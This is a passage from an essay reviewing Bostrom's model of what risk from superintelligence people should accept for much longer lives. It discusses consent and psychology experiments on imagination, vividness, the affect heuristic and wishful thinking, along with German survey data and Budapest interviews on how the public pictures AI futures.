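A heart patient decides for himself whether to have the operation, but nobody has asked most of the world about superintelligence. Häggström thinks developers should first have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand unanimous consent, because that would amount to a total ban. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent.

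A commenter on the forum made a similar complaint about the surgery analogy, and Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision. Someone can work out the consequences of an operation without claiming the right to order it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's main point, because the calculation doesn't entitle any company to act on it for everyone else.

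Bias could also undermine consent, because a majority's agreement is informed only if voters have an accurate idea of both the danger and the benefits. If vivid descriptions of the benefits distort people's judgement, a vote taken after a year of utopian advertising would be weaker evidence of informed consent.

### Other ways to live longer

The patient in the analogy has only one treatment available. Several forum readers objected that humanity might have others, including longevity research, making human researchers more intelligent, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them). One reader complained that Bostrom examined how a medical breakthrough would change his results without estimating how likely such a breakthrough is.

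Suppose ordinary medicine had a 50 per cent chance of giving people now alive the same 1,400 years. Never building superintelligence would then give them 720 years on average instead of 40, and the 97 per cent cut-off would fall to about 49 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the prospect of longer life by other means can justify waiting. His paper says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI. But he told his readers that progress on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. He also suggested that AI short of superintelligence might speed up longevity research, in which case building superintelligence could begin to look less urgent before the most dangerous system existed.

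### Whether anyone would take the gamble

Häggström doubts that ordinary people think about their lives this way. If someone asked them what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, he expects most would reject the question and wouldn't name even 1 per cent. He offers no survey to support this guess.

Bostrom's closest evidence comes from a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in return for excellent health. He takes this as a sign that old people value staying alive more than others suppose. But the patients weren't choosing whether to risk immediate death for a much longer life, and their unwillingness to give up the time they had could make them unwilling to take that risk.

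Refusing it wouldn't necessarily be irrational either. Bostrom notes that people may care about their grandchildren or future generations, and may disagree with him about how risky AI is or how good life would be afterwards. Some may also fear outcomes worse than death. His formula gives disaster a value of zero, but one forum commenter argued that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously should have a lower cut-off.

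### A standard for measuring bias

The calculation mainly concerns the claim that a larger prize makes people accept more danger. It shows that accepting more danger for a larger prize can be reasonable if the assumptions hold, and the worked example extends this to the claim about perceived probability. Neither covers whether people overlook dangers or stop preparing, and Bostrom collected no data on how readers of utopian essays change their minds.

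His formula could still help researchers who compare a vivid page with a plain sentence, because vividness isn't one of its inputs. Two readers who agree about the chance of a longer life, its length and its quality should accept the same maximum risk, whichever text they read. To test whether they do, researchers would have to measure people's estimates of the benefit separately from their feelings about the danger.

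## Experiments on whether imagining an event makes it seem likelier

By Bostrom's calculations, someone who raises her estimate of the chance of a much longer life from 1 to 10 per cent should accept about three times as much risk. Psychologists have studied since the 1970s whether picturing an event makes it seem more likely, though their participants imagined elections, illnesses and cable television rather than AI.

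The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1973. People who use it judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall or picture it. This often works, because common events tend to come to mind more easily than rare ones. It fails when an event is easy to picture for some other reason, such as a recent film about it or a psychologist's instructions to imagine it.

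People can overestimate the likelihood of an event they have imagined without confusing fantasy with fact. Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, argues that memory links mental images to other ideas much as it links things a person has really seen. Someone may know that she only imagined an event, yet find it easier to picture the next time and so judge it likelier. This would explain how films could influence what people expect even when nobody believes them, as Yudkowsky suggested.

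### Elections, arrests and cable television

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the upcoming 1976 US presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better record.

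Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, which made no further difference. Earlier researchers had thought that explaining an event makes it seem likelier because people think up causes for it. Carroll's results suggest that picturing the event may be enough to have this effect.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter extended the work to personal events in 1982, in four experiments with 206 students and 79 homeowners. Students who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think the event was more likely to happen to them. The researchers also went door to door, telling some homeowners about the benefits of a cable television service and asking others to imagine enjoying them. Two to six weeks later, 47.4 per cent of those who had imagined the service agreed to subscribe, compared with 19.5 per cent of those who had only heard about it. Rivadulla-Duró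 also gives these figures.

These percentages are 18 out of 38 people and 8 out of 41. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 8 to 48 percentage points.

The cable test resembles the comparison between a vivid page and a plain sentence. Homeowners who imagined using the service wanted it more than those given the plain version, but the two groups didn't differ in how popular they expected cable television to become. The researchers had expected no difference in these forecasts, because they hadn't asked anyone to imagine other people's behaviour. Still, whether AI will end disease is a question about the world, more like the popularity of cable television than one household's subscription. The result therefore gives better support to the second effect that critics describe, that the prize seems larger, than to the first, that a good outcome seems likelier.

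### Imagining, or just hearing about oneself

Homeowners in the imagining group pictured themselves using the service, so the test could not show whether imagining or the personal appeal made the difference. Thomas, Hannula and Loftus tried to separate the two in *How Self-Relevant Imagination Affects Memory for Behaviour* (2007).

In the first experiment, 48 students who regularly drank caffeinated soft drinks took part in two imagining sessions a week apart. In each session, one group spent 20 seconds picturing themselves choosing something without caffeine. Two weeks after the second session, that group's reported consumption had fallen from 9.0 drinks a week to 4.9. Among students who had instead imagined giving up cigarettes, it fell only from 8.5 to 8.0.

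In the second experiment, some students imagined a scenario and others only read it, and the scenario was either personally relevant or not. The table gives average drinks per week.

| Task | First report | Later report | First report as students later remembered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined a personally relevant scenario | 11.1 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Imagined a less relevant scenario | 11.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
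| Read a personally relevant scenario | 10.0 | 7.0 | 10.2 |
| Read a less relevant scenario | 11.2 | 11.0 | 9.6 |

Drinking fell by 3.0 drinks after participants read a personally relevant scenario and by 5.7 after they imagined one. Imagining a less relevant scenario had little effect. If the same holds for writing about AI, a passage that invites a reader to picture her own mother cured of dementia should affect her more than an equally detailed passage about patients in general.

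The last column gives reason to doubt the size of the change. Students who had imagined the relevant scenario later recalled reporting less than half of what they had originally reported. Their drinking was self-reported, so some of the improvement may have been in what they reported rather than in how much they drank.

### When the event is hard to picture

If people judge an event's likelihood by how easily they can picture it, struggling to picture an event should make it seem less likely. In 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and two other psychologists tested this by describing a disease to students. The symptoms were easy to imagine for some students, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, and hard to imagine for others, such as an inflamed liver. Some students only read the description, while others also tried to picture having the disease.

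The reprinted study *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) found an effect in both directions. Students who imagined symptoms that were easy to picture thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine difficult ones thought it less likely. This is good evidence for the availability heuristic. Students who struggled to imagine an inflamed liver presumably thought about the disease at least as hard as the others, so extra thought alone can't explain why the disease with easy symptoms seemed likelier.

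An invitation to picture an AI paradise could backfire in the same way. Most people can easily imagine a grandmother recognising her family again. They may find it much harder to imagine an ordinary day in a world where nobody has needed to work for fifty years, and if they fail, they may conclude that such a world isn't coming. A good writer can do some of the imagining for them. Amodei, for example, hopes that children will one day hear "disease" as people now hear "scurvy", which gives readers a word that already sounds old-fashioned in place of an absence that is hard to picture. People may also find bad AI futures easier to picture than good ones. If so, spending equal effort on imagining both would do more to make the bad ones seem likely.

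How easily people can imagine a very unlikely event can also affect how much weight they give it. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder case with an incriminating DNA match. According to the paper, jurors took the possibility of a coincidental match more seriously when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match. The researchers varied only how they described the statistic, and some of the variations that influenced jurors had no logical bearing on the case. For AI, this would matter most to sceptics, whose risk cut-offs rise fastest in Bostrom's model.

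### Imagining the same event repeatedly

Readers who follow AI closely may meet similar pictures of paradise many times. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) tested the effect of repetition using everyday events. Thirty university students listed people, places and objects they knew. The researchers combined these at random and gave each student 90 combinations, such as a friend, a stadium and a mobile phone. Students had 12.5 seconds per combination to imagine a new encounter that might happen within five years and would feel positive, negative or neutral.

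The next day, students imagined half of the events three more times. After a ten-minute break, they imagined all 90 events again and rated each on a five-point scale from very implausible to very plausible. By the end, they had imagined half of the events four times that day and the other half once.

| Type of event | Plausibility after one imagining | Plausibility after four | Size of the change (d) |
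|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 | 0.72 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 | 0.89 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 | No reliable change |

The d in the last column measures the change relative to how much it varied from student to student. Values of 0.72 and 0.89 are fairly large for psychology, but the shifts are only a third to a half of a point. Emotional events seemed less plausible than neutral ones at first, and repetition only brought them level. Even after students had imagined the events four times, all three averages were below the midpoint of the scale.

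Szpunar and Schacter asked about plausibility rather than likelihood because they feared that students would rate such odd, specific events as extremely unlikely whatever they had imagined. That was sensible, but plausible events can still be improbable. A reader might come to find it plausible that AI will end ageing and still give it no more than a 5 per cent chance.

The students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in emotional arousal (a correlation of 0.59), ease (0.42) and detail (0.38). How pleasant or unpleasant the events felt had no such relationship, so these results don't suggest that students found events more plausible because they liked them, which is a separate possible cause of optimism. The researchers warn that these are correlations, and that they didn't vary ease, detail or arousal independently.

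### Supposing that something is true

Koehler's review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), offers a possible explanation other than availability. It covers studies in which people became more confident in a possibility after imagining or explaining it. Koehler argues that people do these tasks by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and asking how well it fits the evidence. They neglect the alternatives while doing this, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards.

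On this account, any task that makes someone treat a possibility as true could make it seem likelier, even without a mental picture. Amodei asks readers to suppose that "everything goes right", and people who work through Bostrom's formula suppose for a while that a launch succeeds. An experiment comparing a vivid page with a plain sentence would therefore also need a group that reads neither, because the plain sentence might raise estimates too.

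Merely naming an outcome may make it seem likelier. *Inflation of Conditional Predictions* (Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork, 2006) studied questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The researchers gave 30 students pairs of words and asked what percentage of people would say the second word on hearing the first. The students' average estimate was 49.6 per cent, but the true average was 9.4 per cent. For pairs with a weak but real connection, the estimate was about 62 per cent and the true figure was 4.4 per cent. The researchers think that seeing the second word draws attention to whatever connects it with the first.

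Word association is very different from forecasting, but many questions about AI have this form. Asking how likely superintelligence is to end disease may bring to mind reasons why it would, and asking how likely it is to kill everyone may bring to mind reasons why it would do that. Koriat and colleagues note that people sometimes give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. So a reader could finish an essay more hopeful about paradise and then, when asked about extinction, become more worried about that too.

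The evidence on how to correct inflated estimates of likelihood is mixed. Koriat and colleagues cite a study by Hirt and Markman in which people made less biased estimates after explaining how things might turn out differently. In work by Hoch, people who listed reasons for and against an event gave more weight to whichever side they considered first. But in their own experiments, Koriat and colleagues found that prompting people to consider alternatives did little to reduce inflated estimates.

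### Why more detail can make a story more convincing

Each uncertain detail added to a story makes it less probable, but can also make it more convincing. Tversky and Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In a study published in 1983, they asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break in relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the break in relations occurs whenever both events do.

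For any two events A and B, the rule is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If an AI paradise requires five developments, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A reader who finds every step believable may put the chance much higher, because each step seems to follow naturally from the one before.

Kahneman and Tversky used the term "simulation heuristic" for judging a conclusion by how easily it fits into a good scenario. *Yet Another Look at the Heuristics and Biases Approach* applies this idea to their work, suggesting that their examples may have persuaded people partly because readers could easily imagine them.

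Readers commit this fallacy when they think a full scenario is more likely than one of its parts. A detailed essay doesn't always lead them to do this. Some may take Amodei's details as illustrations and ask only whether something roughly as good could happen, which is more likely than his exact scenario.

### Whether vivid messages persuade

Experiments have not consistently supported advertisers' long-held assumption that vivid messages persuade better than dull ones. In *Detecting and Explaining Vividness Effects in Attitudinal Judgments*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1984) noted that vividness had helped in some experiments, backfired in others and sometimes made no difference. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986), they tried to explain why it so often had no effect on attitudes. The question was still open thirty years later, when Blondé and Girandola (2016) titled their meta-analysis,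 a statistical summary of many studies, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

Kisielius and Sternthal argued that the result depends on whether the information that comes to mind is favourable, and their experiments supported this. Their argument could explain why the commenter found Andreessen's infinitely patient robot tutor awful to imagine. A less vivid promise of better education might not have made her think of a child alone with a machine.

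Other researchers maintain that vivid information does carry too much weight, and *Beyond the Obvious* cites several studies to that effect. The two sets of findings may be compatible. Vivid information may draw attention away from dull information when a reader has both, which can't happen when she reads only one or the other. If so, vividness could matter more in an essay that describes cures in detail and mentions the risks in a single abstract paragraph than in one that describes only the cures.

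### The distance from these tasks to AI

Most of these participants imagined familiar events that might happen to them fairly soon. They knew roughly what an arrest or an election involved, and those who imagined the 1976 election could also consult opinion polls. Nobody has comparable knowledge of life after superintelligence. With little other evidence, people might rely more on how easily they can picture it. Or it might be so hard to picture that the effect disappears or reverses.

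Participants also imagined events because a researcher told them to, sometimes with their eyes closed, whereas someone reading an essay may not form any picture at all. Researchers usually measured beliefs soon after the task. The cable test had a follow-up of several weeks, but the follow-up measured whether people bought something, so it can't show how long a changed estimate of probability lasts.

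The samples were small and mostly students, though students aren't necessarily easier to influence. *Imagery Interventions in Health Behavior* (2018), a meta-analysis of attempts to change health habits through mental imagery, found larger effects on behaviour in older people who weren't students, and in longer and better-designed studies. But the effects on psychological outcomes were smaller, and adopting a healthier habit is different from judging an event more likely.

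The later experiments are also conceptual replications, meaning researchers tested the same idea with new events and measures. They support the general claim that imagining an event can make it seem likelier, but they don't establish that Carroll's election result or the difference in cable subscriptions would reappear in a larger sample using the original procedure.

The availability heuristic applies to imagined catastrophes as well as imagined paradises. Participants in these experiments imagined arrests and diseases as well as prizes, and in Szpunar and Schacter's experiment, imagining events repeatedly increased the perceived plausibility of negative events at least as much as that of positive ones. Someone who has seen a dozen films about murderous machines and read one essay about AI finding cures may have had far more practice picturing catastrophe than paradise.

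Fear may also change what people will support. In a 1985 study by Gregory, Burroughs and Ainslie, which Thomas and colleagues describe, some participants imagined being in a car accident. When callers claiming to be from a consumer group later phoned, these participants agreed more strongly with several statements about traffic safety than people who had imagined something irrelevant.

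## Experiments on whether an attractive outcome makes risk seem smaller

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Reading an essay about AI ending cancer may also make someone think AI is less dangerous, even if she read nothing about its dangers. She might like AI more and therefore judge it safer. She might want the cures so much that she barely distinguishes a 1 per cent chance of getting them from a 10 per cent chance. Or wanting the cures might lead her to expect them. Psychologists have tested all three possibilities, mostly without mentioning AI, and the link between liking something and judging it safe has held up best when other researchers repeated the studies.

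### Liking a technology and judging it safe

In surveys from the 1970s onwards, people who thought a technology very useful tended to think it fairly safe. Among technologies still in use, though, danger and usefulness probably go together, because people tend to ban dangerous ones that aren't useful.

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found that people who liked an activity tended to rate its benefits as high and its risks as low, while those who disliked it did the reverse. This fits the affect heuristic, in which people judge risks and benefits by their overall good or bad feeling about a thing. But Alhakami and Slovic couldn't rule out a more calculating process, in which a person who is asked about the risk of X-rays first subtracts the benefits and reports what is left.

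Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tried to separate the two explanations in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In their first experiment, 54 Australian students rated the risks and benefits of 23 activities and technologies, such as cars and chemical plants. About half had only five seconds per rating, on the theory that hurried people can't weigh pros and cons and rely on their feelings instead. For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between risk and benefit ratings, which would be −1 if the two moved in perfect opposition and 0 if they were unrelated. The correlation averaged −0.37 among hurried students and −0.12 among the others. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07, respectively. When the researchers instead calculated one correlation per student, the gap was smaller (−0.45 against −0.33) and could more easily have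 been due to chance.

Their other experiment is much more like reading a utopian essay. Just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each and rated all three again. Depending on the group, the texts covered only high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. The high-benefit group read, for example, that nuclear power could supply almost unlimited electricity without imported oil. The instructions mentioned that the technologies also had risks but set these aside, much as Amodei set aside most of the dangers of AI in 2024.

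Average ratings mostly moved as the researchers had predicted. After reading about nuclear power's good safety record, students lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing about benefits. Individual students' ratings were much less predictable. A text moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time, stayed the same 31 per cent and moved the opposite way 23 per cent. So a text could raise someone's rating of a technology's benefits without lowering their rating of its risk.

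### What survived in a larger sample

Two decades later, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the Oregon experiment with the same texts and 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. Each text described either risk or benefit, and the table gives the average change in people's rating of the other.

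| What people read about | Unmentioned rating | Average change on the ten-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| High benefits | Risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefits | Risk | −0.14 |
| High risks | Benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risks | Benefit | +0.74 |

Reading only about high benefits made the technologies seem safer. Perceived risk fell by about 7 per cent of the length of the scale, but part of that drop may come from rating the same thing twice, since no group rated the technologies twice without reading a text. The difference between the two groups that read about benefits was smaller, at 0.48 points. Reading about low benefits didn't make the technologies seem riskier, although the affect heuristic predicts that it should.

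The largest change came from reading about high risks, which made the technologies seem one point less useful. If people respond to AI the same way, a frank account of its dangers might reduce the appeal of an AI paradise more than a description of that paradise reduces the fear of disaster.

Neither team showed that feelings caused the changes. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may hear "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good", and that other thought processes could produce the same results. Readers could also have had a sensible reason to change their minds, because the high-benefit text mentioned that nuclear power already produced a substantial share of American electricity, and they might have taken such wide use as a sign that the plants were reasonably safe. A description of life after superintelligence has no similar record of use to cite.

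These texts were also deliberately one-sided. The British study included a group that read about both risks and benefits, but the researchers left it out of their analysis because it couldn't be used to test whether one affects the other. Someone who reads an essay covering both the cures and the dangers would resemble that group more than any in the table.

If the effect does carry over to AI, a benefit could influence a decision in two ways, by raising the risk a reader will accept and by lowering her estimate of that risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that she puts the chance of disaster at 12 per cent and would accept at most 10. An essay about cures persuades her that the benefits are larger, so she would now accept 11 per cent, but she should still refuse. If the essay also makes her feel so good about AI that she lowers her estimate to 10 per cent, she will go ahead, though she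 has learned nothing new about the danger.

### A kiss, an electric shock and a 1 per cent chance

People may also misjudge a gamble when they know the exact odds. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students to choose between $50 in cash and the opportunity to meet and kiss their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 70 per cent took the money. When students had only a 1 per cent chance of winning either prize, 65 per cent preferred the kiss.

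On the usual theory of rational choice, lowering both chances equally shouldn't reverse anyone's preference. If u stands for how much someone values a prize and p for the chance of getting it, then for any p above zero:

if u($50) > u(kiss), then p × u($50) > p × u(kiss)

Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that people judge an emotionally rich prize mainly by how it feels to picture it. A kiss with a 1 per cent chance of happening is about as exciting to picture as a certain one, so the low probability reduces its appeal less than it would for a less emotional prize.

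They found a similar pattern with unpleasant outcomes. Students said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing $20 or receiving a short, painful electric shock. When the chance of losing the money rose from 1 to 99 per cent, the typical payment rose from $1 to $18. The same increase in the chance of a shock raised the payment only from $7 to $10.

This could matter a lot for someone who thinks an AI paradise is unlikely. In the worked example based on Bostrom's model, a 10 per cent chance of the long life justified about three times as much risk as a 1 per cent chance. A reader who feels the same about both chances might accept the higher risk even if she thinks the chance is only 1 per cent. But extinction is an emotional outcome too. The students paid a lot to avoid even a small chance of a shock, so a reader might be very frightened by a 1 per cent chance of disaster and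 hardly more frightened by a 20 per cent chance. Insensitivity to probability could make her too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on which outcome she finds more gripping and how likely each one is.

The kiss result did not replicate. In 2018 the Many Labs 2 project, in which laboratories around the world repeated 28 published findings, gave the choice to about 7,000 people. Lowering the chance to 1 per cent did not make the kiss more popular and, if anything, made it very slightly less popular.

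Other studies support a broader claim, that people pay less attention to probabilities when an outcome stirs emotion. In 2014 Thorsten Pachur and colleagues had people choose between medicines with different side effects, and between losses of money that they had judged as bad as those side effects. They seemed to pay less attention to probabilities when choosing medicines. Emotion may not fully explain this. Peter McGraw and colleagues argued in 2010 that people can easily multiply a sum of money by its probability but can't do the same with a good that has no number attached. If they are right, a plain description of thirty extra healthy years could have the same effect as a moving one, because the difficulty comes from the kind of prize rather than how vividly it is described.

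### Wanting an outcome and expecting it

Desirability bias, which many people think of as wishful thinking, is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely because one wants it. For example, a patient who badly wants an AI-designed cure might persuade herself that one is coming. Researchers have found this bias surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). Most of the evidence that wanting an outcome by itself makes people expect it came from one simple game of chance. A researcher tells a player what share of the cards in a deck are marked and whether drawing a marked card will win or lose money. The player then predicts whether the next card will be marked. People say yes more often when a marked card would win them money. Outside this game, the reviewers found little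 consistent evidence of the effect. Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu had reached a similar view in *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect* (1995), which reports their own repeated attempts to find it.

Even in the card game, players may not believe what they predict. Someone who has to say yes or no, with no good reason to choose either, can guess the outcome she hopes for. Windschitl and colleagues tested this explanation in 2010 and found that desire influenced people's yes-or-no predictions more reliably than their estimates of probability. Someone asked whether AI will end ageing by 2050 might answer yes because she would like it to, and then put the chance at 20 per cent. If researchers studying the effect of utopian essays asked only for a yes or no, they could mistake her hope for a changed belief.

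Optimism is easier to find outside the laboratory. Cade Massey and colleagues reported in 2011 that American football fans predicted too many wins for their favourite teams, even at the end of the season. But fans also follow their favourite teams more closely and think about them more often, so it is hard to isolate the effect of wanting them to win. Joachim Vosgerau argued in 2010 that excitement about a good outcome or dread of a bad one can make it seem more likely. That would explain why some people expect both a paradise and a catastrophe from AI, which wishful thinking alone would not explain.

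Card players also know the exact odds, which leaves little room for hope to influence their estimates. Wishful thinking could be stronger about an AI paradise, because nobody knows the odds of one and readers may wait decades to find out whether they were right. The experiments so far don't provide a good measure of how much stronger it would be.

### How people rate 71 statements about AI

The closest evidence about AI itself comes from surveys led by Philipp Brauner at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,100 members of the German public to rate statements about what AI might do within ten years, such as "improves our health", "creates many jobs" and "destroys humanity". Each person rated a random 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, benefit and overall value (how positive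 or negative the development would be). The researchers converted the answers to scales from −100 to +100.

People were mostly wary, with average ratings of 35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Better health had the highest value, at 24, and people saw little risk in it. But they saw considerable risk in most of the other attractive statements. They rated "increases the wealth of many people" at 25 for risk and only 4 for benefit, so they didn't see an abundant future as especially safe or useful.

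In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI experts. For the comparison by statement, they averaged everyone's ratings of each statement and checked whether statements rated riskier were also rated less useful. For the comparison by person, they averaged each person's ratings and checked whether people who saw more risk in AI also saw less benefit.

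| Correlation between | Public, by statement | Experts, by statement | Public, by person | Experts, by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk and benefit | −0.52 | −0.53 | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Risk and value | −0.80 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.42 |
| Benefit and value | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Likelihood and value | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The bottom row shows that members of the public didn't think the developments they wanted were any more likely than the ones they feared, while experts did, to a moderate degree. This may be wishful thinking, but people may also go into AI research because they already believe it will do good, and some experts may have sound reasons for thinking that the useful applications will arrive first.

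Risk and benefit together predict a statement's overall value very closely. For the public, the best-fitting formula is:

value = 1.4 − 0.504 × risk + 0.710 × benefit

For "improves our health", with a risk of 5.2 and a benefit of 31.1, the formula gives a value of about 21, close to the actual 24. For "destroys humanity", it gives −41, close to the actual −43. The formula accounts for about 96 per cent of the differences in value between statements. The fit is so close that people may have been answering almost the same question three times, by reporting whether each statement sounded good or bad. The affect heuristic would predict this, but it would also happen if "risky" and "bad" meant much the same to them.

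Experts were more positive on average, with 19 for risk, 15 for benefit and −4 for overall value. They thought AI was much more likely to improve health (69, against 20 for the public) and much less likely to destroy humanity (−76 against −20). In the comparison by person, benefit had about three times as much influence as risk on how experts valued AI, but only about twice as much among the public, which could add to concerns that AI developers are too easily swayed by its possible benefits. In the comparison by statement, however, risk had almost the same influence in both groups, and experts differed mainly in giving benefit more weight. The experts were volunteers recruited largely through the researchers' own networks, and most worked in Germany.

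### Why these correlations say little about utopian essays

Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, attributes the inverse relationship between perceived risk and benefit to the affect heuristic. The survey can't establish this because participants didn't read a description of AI's benefits that could have changed their minds.

An invented example shows how the two questions differ. Suppose everyone in the survey reads a utopian essay and then rates both the benefit and the risk of every statement 10 points higher. The essay has made them more worried about AI, yet the correlation between risk and benefit across statements is still −0.52, because adding the same amount to every rating doesn't change the differences between statements. The correlation would also be −0.52 if the essay had instead lowered every risk rating by 10 points.

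Much of the correlation may reflect the statements themselves. Criminal misuse of AI is dangerous and useless to nearly everyone, while help with everyday tasks is useful and mostly harmless, so people can rate both accurately and still produce a negative correlation. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of statements also matters. If a list leaves out developments that are both harmless and pointless, such as AI that names clouds, the remaining statements can show a negative correlation even if risk and benefit are unrelated in general (Berkson's paradox).

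People's backgrounds might explain why those who see more benefit in AI tend to see less risk. In the German sample, older people tended to see more risk and less benefit, while those who felt better prepared to use AI tended to see less risk and more benefit. Familiarity with AI could therefore influence both ratings without either one affecting the other.

The risk scale also didn't measure the probability of disaster alone. A lower rating could mean that someone thinks a development less likely, less harmful or just less unpleasant. The public gave "destroys humanity" a personal risk of 42, well below the 67 for "supervises our private life". They can't have thought surveillance would harm them more than extinction would, so many of them probably took into account how unlikely extinction seemed. The answers are also several years old. Petrova dates them to early 2023, soon after ChatGPT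 set off a surge of news coverage.

In the question closest to caution, the German participants chose one main priority for governing AI. Human control and supervision came first with 45 per cent, followed by transparency with 13 per cent. Many people who want human control may also hope for cures, since they can want the benefits without giving up supervision.

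## Which AI futures members of the public can picture

Brauner and colleagues asked people to rate statements that the researchers had written, so the ratings can't show what people picture when nobody supplies a description. In a study by two researchers at Corvinus University of Budapest, most participants did not have a vivid AI paradise in mind, although critics of wish-fulfilment scenarios usually assume that people do.

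### Sixty interviews in Budapest

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) report interviews with 60 undergraduates aged 19 to 23. None studied a scientific or technical subject or worked in IT. Thirty gave interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and the other thirty between October 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked each student to imagine a good and a bad long-term future with AI and robots, without worrying about how likely either was. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen.

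The students easily pictured bad futures. Many described uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or the television series *Black Mirror*. About a third used a well-known title as shorthand, including one who answered only "Like the Matrix!"

Most descriptions of a good future were short and general. One student said healthcare and education would be much better and every country would be safer. The most common theme was ease, with robots that cook and clean and houses that obey spoken commands. Some students described a good future in detail, but very few mentioned a hopeful film. The examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*, none of which is really about a paradise.

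Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. More than half the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and a smaller group said the good one was. The researchers suspect wishful thinking in some of the smaller group. One student said the good future was easier to imagine because he thought it was more likely and wanted it to happen. Expecting that future seems to have made it easier for him to picture, which is the reverse of the availability heuristic.

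The researchers think films explain the gap, because they supply ready-made plots and characters for disaster but very few for a good future. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report on four workshops with more than 150 experts, suggests that this is partly because stories need conflict, and a perfect world makes a dull story. It also suggests that studios like to finance films that resemble earlier successes, such as the *Terminator* series, whose sixth film was then on its way.

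### What the students took from films

Few students treated films as forecasts. Six said science fiction was entirely unrealistic and two said it was highly realistic. Most of the others thought it exaggerated real problems, and they expected milder versions. A student with this view might dismiss a war against robots but still expect people to become too dependent on machines. Many thought the extreme scenarios were possible only in 100 or 200 years. Modestly good futures, with robots helping around the house, seemed more achievable.

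So the futures these students could picture most easily were often ones they considered unlikely, the opposite of what one would expect from the experiments on imagined events. The students may have discounted their images because they knew where they came from. One said she first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided that things wouldn't happen that way. This is similar to Yudkowsky's description of people remembering a film without believing it. The students' doubts don't contradict the experiments, though, because they might have thought an uprising even less likely if they had never heard of *The Terminator*.

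Films also reached students who didn't watch them. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction, but 50 brought it up without prompting, including seven of the eight who said it hadn't influenced them. People can mention a film that didn't change their minds, and a few students found the films so negative that they became more favourable to AI.

Readers might tone down a utopia in the same way. Someone who doesn't believe AI will cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent could still finish Amodei's essay expecting a cut of a third. The interviews can't show whether this happens, because hardly any of the students had a detailed utopia to tone down.

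### After ChatGPT

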